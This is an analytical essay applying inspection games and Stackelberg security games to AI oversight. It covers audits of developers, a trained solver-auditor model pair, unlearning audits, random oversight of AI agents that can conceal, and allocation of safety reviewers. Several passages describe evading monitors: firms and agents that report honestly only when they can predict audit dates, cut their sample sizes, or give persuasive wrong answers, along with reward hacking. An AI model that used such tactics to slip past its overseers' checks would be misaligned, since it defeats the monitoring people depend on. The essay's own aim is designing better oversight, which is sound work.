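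Language models may also recognise the investment game, which researchers have written about since 1995. Yan and colleagues asked each model to imagine being a behavioural economist and then described the experiment. GPT-4.1's close match with human behaviour could therefore come from published results in its training data, but they did not test this. Familiarity with the game can't easily explain why the two copies of Qwen behaved differently, because both came from the same model and were presumably trained on the same economics texts.

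The investment game also measures the wrong quality for many uses of AI. It tests whether a partner will share money, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a drug wants to know whether the answer is correct. Checking a partner's work is closer to that decision, because it depends on how accurate the partner is and takes time or money. It is also easier to study outside the laboratory. Chen notes that the logs of a multi-agent system already show which agent verifies which. A company could run its agents on its own tasks with and without access to a teammate's record, and compare how often they check, how many errors they miss and how much time they lose.

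## Audits and the incentive to comply

The inspection game models a contest between an auditor, who must spend resources to check, and a party tempted to break a rule. A developer under audit has more reason to break a rule when it expects few checks, and the auditor has more reason to check when it expects violations. The teammate in Chen's escape-room experiment followed a script, so unlike a developer, it couldn't take advantage when the other agents checked it less.

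### Deriving the inspection game

Suppose a rule requires a developer to test every update before release. If the developer skips the tests, it gains 2 when the auditor doesn't check and loses 8 when the auditor does. If it complies, it gets 0. The auditor loses 1 by checking and gains 10 by catching a violation, so a check that catches one leaves it with 9. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the developer's payoff first.

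| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | −8, 9 | 2, 0 |
| Developer complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, because with any pair of fixed choices, one side gains by switching. If the auditor always checks, the developer complies, and the auditor can then save 1 by not checking. If the auditor never checks, the developer violates, and a check is then worth 9 to the auditor.

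If the auditor checks with probability *c*, the developer's expected payoff from violating is

2(1 − *c*) − 8*c* = 2 − 10*c*.

This equals the 0 from compliance when *c* = 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. If the developer violates with probability *v*, the auditor's expected payoff from a check is

9*v* − (1 − *v*) = 10*v* − 1,

which equals the 0 from not checking when *v* = 0.1. In equilibrium the auditor therefore checks 20% of the time and the developer violates 10% of the time.

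Rauhut and Junker (2009) derive the general result in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. The violation rate is the cost of a check divided by the auditor's reward for catching a violation, here 1/10. The checking rate is the developer's gain from a violation divided by the penalty, here 2/10, where the penalty is the difference between the developer's payoffs from an undetected and a detected violation. So the violation rate depends only on the auditor's payoffs, and the checking rate only on the developer's.

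### The paradox of penalties

If the developer's loss doubles from 8 to 16, a violation is worth 2 − 18*c* on average, so the auditor needs to check only 2/18 of the time, or about 11%, to make the developer indifferent. The violation rate stays at 10% because the auditor's own payoffs haven't changed. This is the paradox of penalties, which the political scientist George Tsebelis set out in 1989 and 1990.

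A larger penalty may not reduce violations for long, because the auditor responds to it too. At first, the larger penalty deters the developer, who violates less often. Audits then catch too few violations to justify their cost, so the auditor cuts back until violating is worthwhile again. Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime treats the chance of detection as fixed, so a larger penalty always makes violations less attractive. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) offers the auditor's response as an explanation for why many field studies found no fall in crime when punishments rose, although others did find one.

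Cheaper checks do reduce violations. If a check costs 0.5 instead of 1, the violation rate falls to 5%. A larger reward for catches also reduces violations, so in theory a larger fine deters them if the auditor keeps the increase. With the additional 8, a catch is worth 18 to the auditor, and the violation rate falls to 1/18, or 5.6%. A bonus for compliance can increase violations. If the auditor must pay 2 to every developer it checks and finds compliant, checks cost it more, and the violation rate must reach 3/12, or 25%, before they are worthwhile.

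### Committing to a checking rate

An auditor avoids the paradox if it can commit to a checking rate in advance. If it commits to checking 21% of the time, the developer expects 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 from a violation and complies every time. Larger penalties then become useful because they let the auditor check less often and save money. With a loss of 16, checking 12% of the time is enough to deter every violation.

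Whether the auditor wants to make this commitment depends on what it cares about. With the payoffs in the table, committing to 21% gives it −0.21 per case because it catches nobody, while the equilibrium without commitment gives it 0. Because these payoffs reward the auditor for catching violations, it would do better by committing to 19%. The developer would then violate every time, for an expected gain of 0.1, and the auditor would receive 0.19 × 9 = 1.71 per case.

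Suppose instead that each violation also costs the auditor 20, whether or not it catches the developer, because it is held responsible for harm to the public. The equilibrium without commitment stays the same, since a check comes too late to prevent the harm, and the auditor loses 2 per case on average. Committing to check 21% of cases reduces the loss to 0.21. The commitment is worthwhile if a violation costs the auditor more than about 2.

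The commitment to audit is hard to keep because, once every developer complies, the auditor is tempted to stop checking, like the regulators who were rewarded for each catch. A law that fixes the number of audits, or a budget that the auditor can spend only on audits, would remove the temptation.

### How people play the game

Rauhut and Junker ran the game with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half of them could steal from one another, and each of the others could pay to check one potential thief. A thief gained 5 points per theft, and the victim lost 10. A check cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. The penalty for an exposed thief was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 in the other 15. The penalty rose halfway through one experiment and fell halfway through the other. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

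| | Equilibrium | Penalty raised halfway | Penalty lowered halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Checks, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Checks, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

People checked less when the penalty was high, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. They also stole less, which the theory rules out. Even so, many stole often enough to lose money. With a penalty of 25, stealing is profitable only if the chance of a check is below 20%. At a 40% chance, a thief could expect to lose 5 points per theft, yet more than a third of potential thieves stole in most rounds.

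To explain this, Rauhut and Junker simulated players who knew only their own payoffs and how often their past opponents had stolen or checked. When the players responded perfectly to that record, the rates of stealing and checking swung widely but averaged out at the equilibrium. The simulations resembled the human results when random noise had about as much weight in each decision as the payoffs. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. The fit is suggestive at best, since they chose the amount of noise to match the data and acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the kind of noise.

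Other experiments also find that fines deter. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) tested an inspection game in which theory predicts that fines reduce violations and that bonuses for compliance increase violations. Fines did reduce violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) found that enforcers did the opposite of what the paradox predicts. They put 675 people in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. Another saw the penalty for taking them and chose a detection probability between 25% and 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. Enforcers chose more detection at higher penalties when a person had set the penalty, but the penalty made no difference when a computer had drawn it at random. Catching someone returned the points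 to the charity instead of rewarding the enforcer, so the experiment probably measures a sense of duty more than the calculation in the inspection game.

The potential takers in that experiment estimated the same probability of detection at every penalty, even though they earned money for accurate estimates. A government that raises the maximum fine for unsafe AI therefore shouldn't assume that developers will also expect more inspections. But the laboratory results suggest that the fine itself will deter some violations, even if auditors inspect less. A company with a compliance department may predict audits better than the laboratory subjects did, which would bring its behavior closer to the paradox.

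### Training a solver and an auditor

A developer can also train one language model to check another, with the training rewards acting as the payoffs. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained such a pair on programming problems. In their sense of the word, a model has an "incentive" to do something if training on its rewards makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

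Their theory is the inspection game with a penalty to the auditor for false alarms. A violation is a persuasive but wrong answer, which ordinary training can encourage if raters like how it sounds. With the payoffs from the example above, their formula gives the same 10% violation rate and 20% checking rate. If each check of an honest answer lowers the auditor's payoff by another 2, violations rise to 25%, for the same reason as with the bonus.

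Agarwal and colleagues want models to answer honestly with very few checks, but that outcome isn't an equilibrium. They try to keep the models near it by changing the rewards during training. This could work because training changes a model's behaviour gradually, so they can adjust the rewards again before the models settle into answering dishonestly.

Each problem in the experiment went through three steps:

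1. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer.
2. If there was a program, the auditor wrote one test that it expected the program to fail, or declined.
3. A computer ran the auditor's test and the benchmark's own tests, and gave both models rewards that depended on the combined result.

Both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Training lasted 80 rounds, each with 75 steps for the solver and then 75 for the auditor. Before each round, a controller picked one of eight reward tables, favouring those that had recently done well but still trying the others. It rated the tables by a score representing the human overseers' preferences: 1 for a correct program that passed the audit, 0.5 for an error the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error the auditor missed.

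The researchers compared this method with three others that used the same total number of training steps. The table shows how often the trained solver gave a wrong program on 200 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each. Before training, the solver gave a wrong program 61.9% of the time.

| Method | Rewards | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing rewards | One of eight tables, picked each round | 28.6% |
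| Fixed penalties | One table with penalties for both models | 59.8% |
| Fixed right-or-wrong | 1 for success and 0 otherwise, for both models | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise | 62.2% |

On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest questions, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the fixed right-or-wrong method. But it solved fewer problems because it declined so many, and it did worse than the untrained model by the researchers' own score.

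Most of the improvement seems to have come from knowing when to decline. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to answer all 200 problems, 58% of its programs were wrong, not far below the 61.9% before training. On the problems it would have declined, 86% were wrong. Knowing when to decline is still a useful skill, and simpler rewards don't easily produce it. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining declined 97.5% of the time.

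Partway through the fixed-penalty run, the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with the inspection game, in which checking stops being worthwhile for the auditor as correct programs become common. That explanation is incomplete, because the solver was still wrong on about 60% of held-out problems. The auditor's rewards may be just as important. It gained 1 for a catch, lost 1 for a false alarm and lost 2 for an invalid test, but had no penalty for declining to test a faulty program. An auditor that often wrote invalid tests would therefore learn to decline, however many programs were faulty.

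It is also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. The controller used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value differed by less than 0.02, so choosing tables at random might have worked as well. Each method had only one training run, so luck could explain some of the differences between methods, although a drop from about 60% to 29% is large.

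Agarwal and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, a form of commitment in which a trusted judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The solver would always face some chance of review, even if the auditor stopped flagging answers, and the judge could penalise the auditor for errors it had let through. In the worked example, random review of just over 20% of answers would deter violations even without the auditor.

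### Auditing data removal

Privacy laws in the European Union and China let people require a company to delete their data, but a model trained on the data may still reflect it. Machine unlearning alters the model to remove that influence without retraining it from scratch. This tends to make the model less accurate, so a developer has a reason to do it badly. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models the audits that might prevent this.

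Violations in their game are a matter of degree. The developer chooses a number *ε*, where 0 means complete removal and larger values mean that more of the data's influence remains. The auditor chooses how many tests to run. In the best case, a single test misses the remaining influence with probability e^(−*ε*), so *m* independent tests all miss it with probability e^(−*mε*). If any test finds it, the developer pays a fine *p* and must remove the data properly. The auditor receives the fine and pays *c* for each test. When the developer can't see the number of tests in advance, the auditor does best with

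*m* = ln(*pε*/*c*)/*ε*,

or no tests at all if *pε* is below *c*.

With a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test and *ε* at 0.1, the auditor runs 6.9 tests on average and catches the developer half the time. If *ε* is 0.5, it runs 4.6 tests and catches the developer 90% of the time, because poor removal is easy to spot. As more people ask for deletion, full removal does more damage to the model, so the developer removes the data less thoroughly. Surprisingly, when fines are high and there are already many requests, the auditor should respond to further requests by running fewer tests. Lin and colleagues note that China's 2025 rules call for less frequent audits, but a regulator could have many other reasons for that.

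The paradox of penalties doesn't apply to this game, where the auditor keeps the fine. In simulations based on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, higher fines led to more thorough removal, but raising the fine beyond about twice the cost of a test made little further difference.

Lin and colleagues then let the auditor announce the number of tests before the developer acts. This always raises the auditor's total payoff, as commitment did in the inspection game. In the simulations, the auditor's payoff rose by up to 563% and the developer's by up to 41%. The 563% figure is hard to interpret because the auditor's payoff adds money to a measure of removal, using weights the researchers picked. An announcement also doesn't guarantee better removal. If the auditor cares enough about its budget, it announces fewer tests than it would otherwise run, and the developer leaves more of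 the data's influence in place. The auditor in the worked example committed to checking 19% of the time for the same reason.

The detection rates are optimistic because the model assumes that every test is as powerful as theory allows and that errors in different tests are unrelated. In practice, several tests of one AI model may well miss the same problems.

### Firms that adapt to monitoring

Many rules on AI and online platforms require regular reports instead of a single audit. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, makes the largest platforms publish reports on content moderation every six months. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests how well different audit policies handle firms that adjust their reports to the audits. A simulated firm reports a number between 0 and 1, such as an error rate, in each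 of 12 rounds. The auditor checks the number in some rounds and flags any discrepancy too large to be sampling error. The results show what each policy would miss but not how real firms behave, because the simulated firms follow fixed scripts and have no payoffs.

One script overstates the true figure by 0.05 in every round. Auditing every third round caught it after 2 rounds, and four randomly timed audits caught it after an average of 1.3. More frequent audits don't help against a firm that bases its report on a smaller sample. When the true figure is 0.5, a gap must exceed 0.031 to be flagged in a sample of 1,000, but 0.098 in a sample of 100, so a firm that cut its sample to 100 could overstate by 0.05 in every round without being flagged. Requiring a sample of at least 500 exposed such a firm at the first audit, but the rule would also flag a firm that really has few cases to report.

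Another script reports honestly in rounds the firm knows the auditor will check and overstates in the rest. None of the five audit policies caught it when the firm knew the schedule. One policy was designed to audit every round after a suspicious gap, but its audits never found one. Burnat and Davidson then kept the dates of the random audits secret. In all 30 simulations, the audits caught firms that overstated every time, after an average of 1.3 rounds, and firms that guessed the dates, after an average of 2.1 rounds.

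An auditor that commits to a checking rate should publish that rate but keep the audit dates secret. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) similarly concludes that rare random audits deter violations by AI agents only if the evidence survives and the agents can't learn the audit dates in advance.

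## Allocating defences against attackers

The auditor in the inspection game decides how often to check a single developer. A company that runs several AI services also has to decide which ones to check. If its reviewers always watch the most valuable service, an attacker who notices this can attack another. A security game models this problem as a Stackelberg game in which a defender spreads limited protection over several targets and an attacker picks one.

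### The formal model

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) sets out a compact version of the game. The defender has *m* identical resources, such as guards or reviewers, and each can protect any one of *n* targets. There are more targets than resources, so the defender commits to a probability *c*ₜ that each target *t* is protected. These coverage probabilities can add up to at most *m*. The attacker observes them, but not where the resources are at any moment, and then attacks one target.

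Each target has four payoffs, because the attacker and the defender each have one for an attack on the target when it is guarded and one for when it is not. If the attacker gets *G*ₜ from a guarded target and *U*ₜ from an unguarded one, his expected payoff from attacking it is

*c*ₜ*G*ₜ + (1 − *c*ₜ)*U*ₜ.

The defender's expected payoff has the same form, with the defender's own two values replacing *G*ₜ and *U*ₜ. Protection always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For example, an attacker may want publicity, while the defender cares about harm to customers.

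The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it is guarded. This assumption makes large games solvable, because the defender only has to choose the probability of guarding each target. With 10 resources and 100 targets, that means choosing 100 probabilities, even though there are about 17 trillion ways to place the resources.

### One reviewer and two services

Suppose a company has one security reviewer and two AI services. An attacker who targets the first service gains 8 if it is unguarded and loses 2 if it is guarded. For the second service, he gains 4 or loses 1. The company loses as much as the attacker gains when the attacked service is unguarded, and nothing when it is guarded.

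If the reviewer guards the first service with probability *c* and the second with probability 1 − *c*, the attacker expects a payoff of 8 − 10*c* from attacking the first and 5*c* − 1 from attacking the second. These payoffs are equal at *c* = 0.6, where both are 2. The table compares this split with other ways of dividing the reviewer's time.

| Coverage of first service | Attacker's payoff, first service | Attacker's payoff, second service | Service attacked | Company's expected loss |
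|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | First | 4 |
| 59% | 2.1 | 1.95 | First | 3.28 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | Either | 2.4 if second, 3.2 if first |
| 61% | 1.9 | 2.05 | Second | 2.44 |
| 100% | −2 | 4 | Second | 4 |

An even split loses as much as leaving the second service unguarded. The company's lowest possible expected loss is 2.4, which it gets with 60% on the first service if the attacker, who is then indifferent between the two, chooses the second.

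Kiekintveld and colleagues' ORIGAMI method finds such solutions by adding coverage in steps. It first covers the target worth most to the attacker until the next one is equally attractive. It then covers both at rates that keep them equal, adds a third once that is equally attractive too, and continues until the resources run out or more coverage can't make the best targets less attractive. In the example, 40% coverage lowers the attacker's payoff from the first service from 8 to 4, level with the second. Of the reviewer's remaining 60%, 20 points go to the first service and 40 to the second, because coverage of the second lowers the attacker's payoff half as fast. The final split is 60% and 40%.

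The best defence may leave some targets unprotected. *Stackelberg Games with Applications to Security*, by An, Kiekintveld and Jiang, gives an example with one air marshal and four flights, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to an attacker if unguarded and 0 if guarded. The best strategy is to guard them with probabilities of about 54%, 38%, 8% and 0%. The attacker then expects 1.85 from any of the first three flights, so he has no reason to attack the fourth, which is worth only 1.

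If the attacker's best available payoff is *x*, each target worth more than *x* to him when unguarded needs coverage of

*c*ₜ = (*U*ₜ − *x*)/(*U*ₜ − *G*ₜ).

The defender's payoffs do not appear in this formula. If the company lost 100 instead of 4 from an unguarded attack on the second service, it would still divide the reviewer's time 60–40. The only change is that it would now prefer the attacker, who is indifferent between the two services, to attack the first. The inspection game works the same way, because the auditor's checking rate depends on the developer's payoffs. A company that uses this method therefore needs a good estimate of what attackers want.

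The formula applies when any resource can protect any single target. It doesn't apply to air marshals, who have to fly tours that bring them home. A more general method takes each target in turn, finds the best coverage that would lead the attacker to choose that target, and keeps the best result overall. In the example, the attacker chooses the first service only if its coverage is at most 60%, and the company then loses at least 3.2. He chooses the second only if the first has at least 60% coverage, and the company then loses at least 2.4. The company therefore chooses coverage that leads him to attack the second.

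The company may not know whether attackers can observe its defences. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, prove that when any resource can protect any single target, the best coverage to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who can't observe it. In the example, the company would therefore still divide the reviewer's time 60–40 against such an attacker. The attacker would choose the first service a third of the time, and the company would lose 2.67 on average.

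### When the attacker is indifferent

The loss of 2.4 depends on an indifferent attacker doing what is best for the company. An equilibrium with this assumption is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent attacker does what is worst for the company, and such an equilibrium may not exist. In the example, the company loses 2.44 with 61% coverage of the first service and 2.404 with 60.1%, so its loss keeps falling as coverage approaches 60%. But at exactly 60%, the attacker's worst choice for the company raises the loss to 3.2, so no level of coverage is optimal.

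Ties are normal in security games, because a defender that uses its resources well leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker. Modellers usually justify assuming that the attacker will choose the target best for the defender by arguing that the defender can bring about this choice with a tiny adjustment, such as the move from 60% to 61%.

A small change in coverage isn't always enough to make the attacker choose the target the defender prefers. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) describes a game with four targets and one resource that can cover only certain combinations of them. In the strong equilibrium, the defender's expected loss is 0.33 if the attacker chooses the target the defender prefers, but no small change in coverage makes the attacker favour that target. The lowest loss the defender can guarantee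 with small changes is about 0.67, while a quite different coverage guarantees about 0.5. A company whose reviewers each cover a fixed set of services could have the same problem.

Even a successful adjustment leaves little room for error. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that for almost all payoffs in a finite Stackelberg game, the leader's best commitment is either a single action or a fragile mixture, where the follower has another reply that is just as good for him but worse for the leader. In the example, an attacker facing 61% coverage loses only 0.15 if he mistakenly chooses the first service, but the company's loss rises from 2.44 to 3.12. At 65% coverage, he would lose 0.75 by making the same mistake, and the company's loss would rise only from 2.6 to 2.8. A company that doubts its attackers are so precise might accept a loss of 2.6 instead of 2.44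 to limit the damage from such mistakes.

With several defenders, it is unclear which choice by the attacker would count as favourable. If two companies each run one of the services, each wants the attacker to choose the other's. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) gives an example in which each defender assumes the attacker will choose the other, so neither sees a need for protection.

### Three proposed uses in AI

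In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using security games at three stages of a language model's life cycle. They cite these games' record in protecting airports and ports, but report no experiments and do not work out payoffs for any of the three uses.

| Use | Targets | Resources | What the payoffs measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing training feedback | Items of human feedback | Checks by people or weaker language models | How far corrupted feedback would push the model towards unwanted behaviour |
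| Assigning evaluators | Domains such as coding, medicine and law | Human experts, weaker language models and teams of agents | Harm from unsafe behaviour in each domain |
| Assigning models to tasks | Tasks or fields of application | Limited capacity on models that differ in ability, reliability and cost | Harm from a failure or a successful attack on each task |

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1% to 5% of these judgements shifted a model's outputs. They want the developer to commit to a policy of random audits, weighted towards influential items and people whose ratings look unusual. Dishonest raters wouldn't see the whole policy, but they might learn whose work the developer tends to recheck, so Kim and colleagues make the cautious assumption that these raters see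 all of it.

They concede that the payoffs would be hard to estimate, since the developer would have to know how much a given piece of feedback changes the finished model. Noise, collusion between raters and changes in the data make this harder. They also leave open how to randomise audits that attackers can partly observe and what the method could guarantee against attackers weaker than the game assumes.

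A single judgement also seems too small to be a target if an attacker has to corrupt at least 1% of all judgements. Treating each rater as a target would fit the game better, although collusion between raters would still be an attack on several targets at once. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies a related problem, in which one auditor commits to a probability of auditing each report from many different agents. Finding the best commitment is computationally hard in general, even with two followers.

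A company can't test everything about a model before release. Coding errors may be frequent but fairly harmless, while medical errors may be rarer and far more damaging. The company would use the game to decide how much reviewer time each domain gets, and the reviewers would then choose their own tests.

Kim and colleagues say that the payoffs should reflect rare disasters as well as average error, but that they don't know how to calibrate the payoffs to do this. Human reviewers, language models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no common way to represent all three as resources. Many tasks combine several domains, so it is unclear what counts as one target. There is also little data on real attackers, and both attackers and models change over time.

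The attacker in this proposal can also represent uncertainty about where the model will fail. Treating accidental failures this way can waste reviewer time, because they don't move to wherever reviewers are absent. Suppose the 8 and 4 in the earlier example were losses from accidents, equally likely in either service. The 60–40 split would lose 2.8 on average, while guarding only the first service would lose 2.

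A provider with several models could reserve its most reliable ones for the tasks where failure would do most harm. An attacker would look for valuable tasks that the provider has left to weaker models. Kim and colleagues concede that the assignments would have to work in real time, and that a game with a single round of commitment and response may be too simple. The provider wouldn't know each model's risks in advance and would have to learn them while relying on the assignments. Tasks are open-ended, and some failures appear late or only when models interact.

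The basic game is also only a loose fit for this use, because every task gets some model. "Guarded" would have to mean that a task gets a strong model. With more than two models, four payoffs per task would not be enough.

None of the three proposals appears to have a published implementation. *VCAO* (2026) comes closest in method, using a Stackelberg security game to direct AI tools that search operating-system code for flaws. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) is close in subject to the first proposal. It allocates a limited number of thorough checks to the rewards a model receives in training, to counter answers that earn undeservedly high rewards.

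*Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (2026) is closer to the third proposal. It uses a different kind of game to divide work among specialised models, and the payoffs don't include safety. The resulting system was safer than one trained on all the data together. But on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, attacks succeeded 19% of the time on average, compared with 8% for a system that combined its models in a more conventional way.

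### Cheap and repeated attacks

Someone caught attacking an airport is unlikely to get a second try. With software, an attacker may lose little from a failed attack and can often repeat it. If the reviewer in the example moves at random between attempts and covers the first service 60% of the time, an attacker who tries that service five times has a 92% chance of finding it unguarded at least once.

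If the attacker loses 2 with each failure but can keep trying, he fails 1.5 times on average before succeeding. The first service is then worth 8 − 3 = 5 to him, and the company loses the full 8 instead of 2.4. Raising coverage of the first service above about 69% would only send him to the second, where he would eventually succeed and the company would lose 4. Random protection works much better if detection has lasting consequences, such as a closed account or a repair that blocks the same attack next time.

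An attacker may also strike several targets at once. In the example, he would attack any service where his expected payoff was above 0. Under the 60–40 split he would attack both, and the company's expected loss would be 3.2 + 2.4 = 5.6. The company would do better to guard the first service slightly more than 80% of the time. The attacker would then leave that service alone, and the expected loss would fall to about 3.2, all from the second.

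Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with two targets in which the defender's best choice of which one to guard changes if the attacker can attack both. The attacker prefers the first target even when it is guarded, so a defender who expects one attack should always guard it. If the attacker can hit both targets, the defender should always guard the second, because protection prevents more damage there.

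In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that the assumption of a single target and a fixed capacity to attack "rarely holds in practice". In their model, the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each can hit may all change from round to round. The defender learns from past attacks, and its average shortfall against the best fixed coverage chosen with hindsight shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. They tested the method only in simulations, and their model assumes that the players know one another's payoffs.

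### Services that share a weakness

The assumption of independent payoffs is also doubtful for AI services, since many of them run on the same underlying model. Suppose a successful attack on either service in the example exposes both, so that the attacker gains 12 and the company loses 12, while the attacker's losses from failed attacks stay the same. The best split is then about 48% for the first service and 52% for the second. The less valuable service needs slightly more protection because the attacker now gains just as much from a successful attack on it and loses less if the attack fails. If the company kept the 60–40 split, he would attack the second service and the company's expected loss would be 7.2 instead of about 5.8.

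*Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) studies games in which the damage from several attacks isn't the sum of what each would cause alone, and notes that earlier work had left open how hard such games are to solve. A defender also has to know which services share a weakness, but may discover this only after an attack.

Sharing also helps the defender, because one repair can protect every service that uses the repaired component. A model of a guard who moves from place to place captures this poorly. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses a different Stackelberg game, in which the defender invests in finding weaknesses before attackers do and in repairing the damage faster when that fails. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Faster repair can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a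 successful attack less likely, because it gives the attacker less time to benefit.

Majumdar and Chavan also prove that continued testing and repair will eventually block every attack in a finite set, provided testing can still find each remaining weakness and repairs work and last. If new features keep adding possible attacks, each attack is still blocked eventually, but there may never be a time when all of them are, so a company with a good record of repairs can still be at risk.

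The basic security game is most useful for allocating protection that is scarce and hard to copy. An automated filter can run on every service at once, so the company doesn't have to choose where to put it. But an expert who takes a week to examine one service can't cover them all, so it makes sense to send her where an attacker would gain most and to keep her visits unpredictable. Assigning evaluators therefore seems to me the most promising of the three proposals, at least against deliberate attackers rather than accidents.

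Researchers have applied game theory to cybersecurity for longer than to AI deployment, and the results give reason for caution. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) reviewed 80 technical papers and found that all the models gave at least partial guidance, but that practitioners scarcely used them, as far as the reviewers knew. One reason is that the models need information about attackers that defenders seldom have. Another is that some models, such as those for tuning intrusion detectors, give a solution for one fixed set of numbers but no method for updating it. An AI company that changes its AI models every few months would have to recalculate its defensive coverage at least as often.

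## The field record of security games

Security games for AI are still proposals, but police, air marshals, the US Coast Guard and park rangers have used or tested other security games to plan patrols since 2007. The patrol-planning software is itself a deployed AI system, although it is used to guard physical places. An and Tambe survey the main examples in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*. Most of them came from Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California.

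| System | User | What it schedules | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Road checkpoints and dog patrols | August 2007 |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service | Marshals on international flights | October 2009, as a pilot |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Boat patrols in ports, later ferry escorts | April 2011, in Boston |
| TRUSTS | Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department | Fare inspections on trains and at stations | Controlled trial in 2013 |
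| PAWS | Park rangers in Uganda and elsewhere | Patrols against poaching | Field tests by 2016 |

### How ARMOR produced a schedule

Before ARMOR, the airport police staffed one checkpoint a day, rotating through the roads in a fixed order. Anyone who watched long enough could predict which road would be next. ARMOR solves a security game with several types of attacker and draws each schedule at random from the solution.

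*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) explains how the payoffs were set. Security experts supplied confidential formulas based on how likely a checkpoint is to stop an attacker, how much damage he could do by using that road, and how capable he is. The formulas also account for conditions such as passenger numbers, so officers didn't have to enter new payoffs every day. Because nobody could ask attackers what they wanted, the experts also estimated the attackers' payoffs and the probability of each type of attacker. For example, they might put the chance of a well-funded group at 20% and that of an amateur at 80%.

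Officers could force or forbid a checkpoint at a particular place and time, or edit the finished schedule. ARMOR displayed an alert if their changes produced a checkpoint that the game would make very unlikely. Officers rarely used these options, but Pita, Bellamane and colleagues consider them important for winning the police's confidence (*Security Applications*). Overrides can also undo some of the game's benefit, though how much was still unknown. An early version that dictated the dog patrols in great detail was unpopular, so the developers learned to leave officers some freedom.

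IRIS, which schedules air marshals, calculates each flight's payoffs from scores for features that flights share. In a test region, one week of flights contained 2,571 possible targets, which would have required entering 10,284 payoffs individually. Scoring shared features reduced the number of entries to 114, but a mistake in one score can distort the payoffs of every flight with that feature.

### Simulations and laboratory tests

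The schedule is mathematically guaranteed to be the best available against an attacker who fits the model, so a simulation with that kind of attacker can measure the schedule's advantage but can never show that another schedule is better. In simulations with ARMOR's own payoffs, Jain and colleagues found that three dog teams on the game's schedule gave the police an average payoff of 1.11, compared with −1.47 for six teams spread evenly at random. With invented payoffs for real flights, an even random schedule achieved 81% of the game's payoff in the largest region.

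Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, tested how errors in the payoffs affect the best schedule. They quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack. The best schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This is a fairly easy test, because the attacker's payoffs usually affect the schedule more than the defender's do. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that other changes in the payoffs could alter the schedule completely.

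Laboratory experiments replace the model's attacker with a person. In a game about pirates and treasure, people chose which target to raid and earned money if they succeeded. In some versions they first learned something about how often each target was guarded, and in others they had no information about the defence. Schedules from ARMOR's method did better than uniformly random ones in every version. This is better evidence than a simulation, although volunteers in a laboratory may behave differently from terrorists who have spent months planning an attack.

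### Expert opinion and before-and-after comparisons

An assistant chief of the airport police told a congressional committee in 2008 that the airport was safer than it had been 18 months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. The Air Marshal Service reviewed IRIS internally before starting its pilot, but released no details. Experts like these could probably spot an obvious flaw in a schedule, but they can't tell how many attacks it deterred any better than anyone else can.

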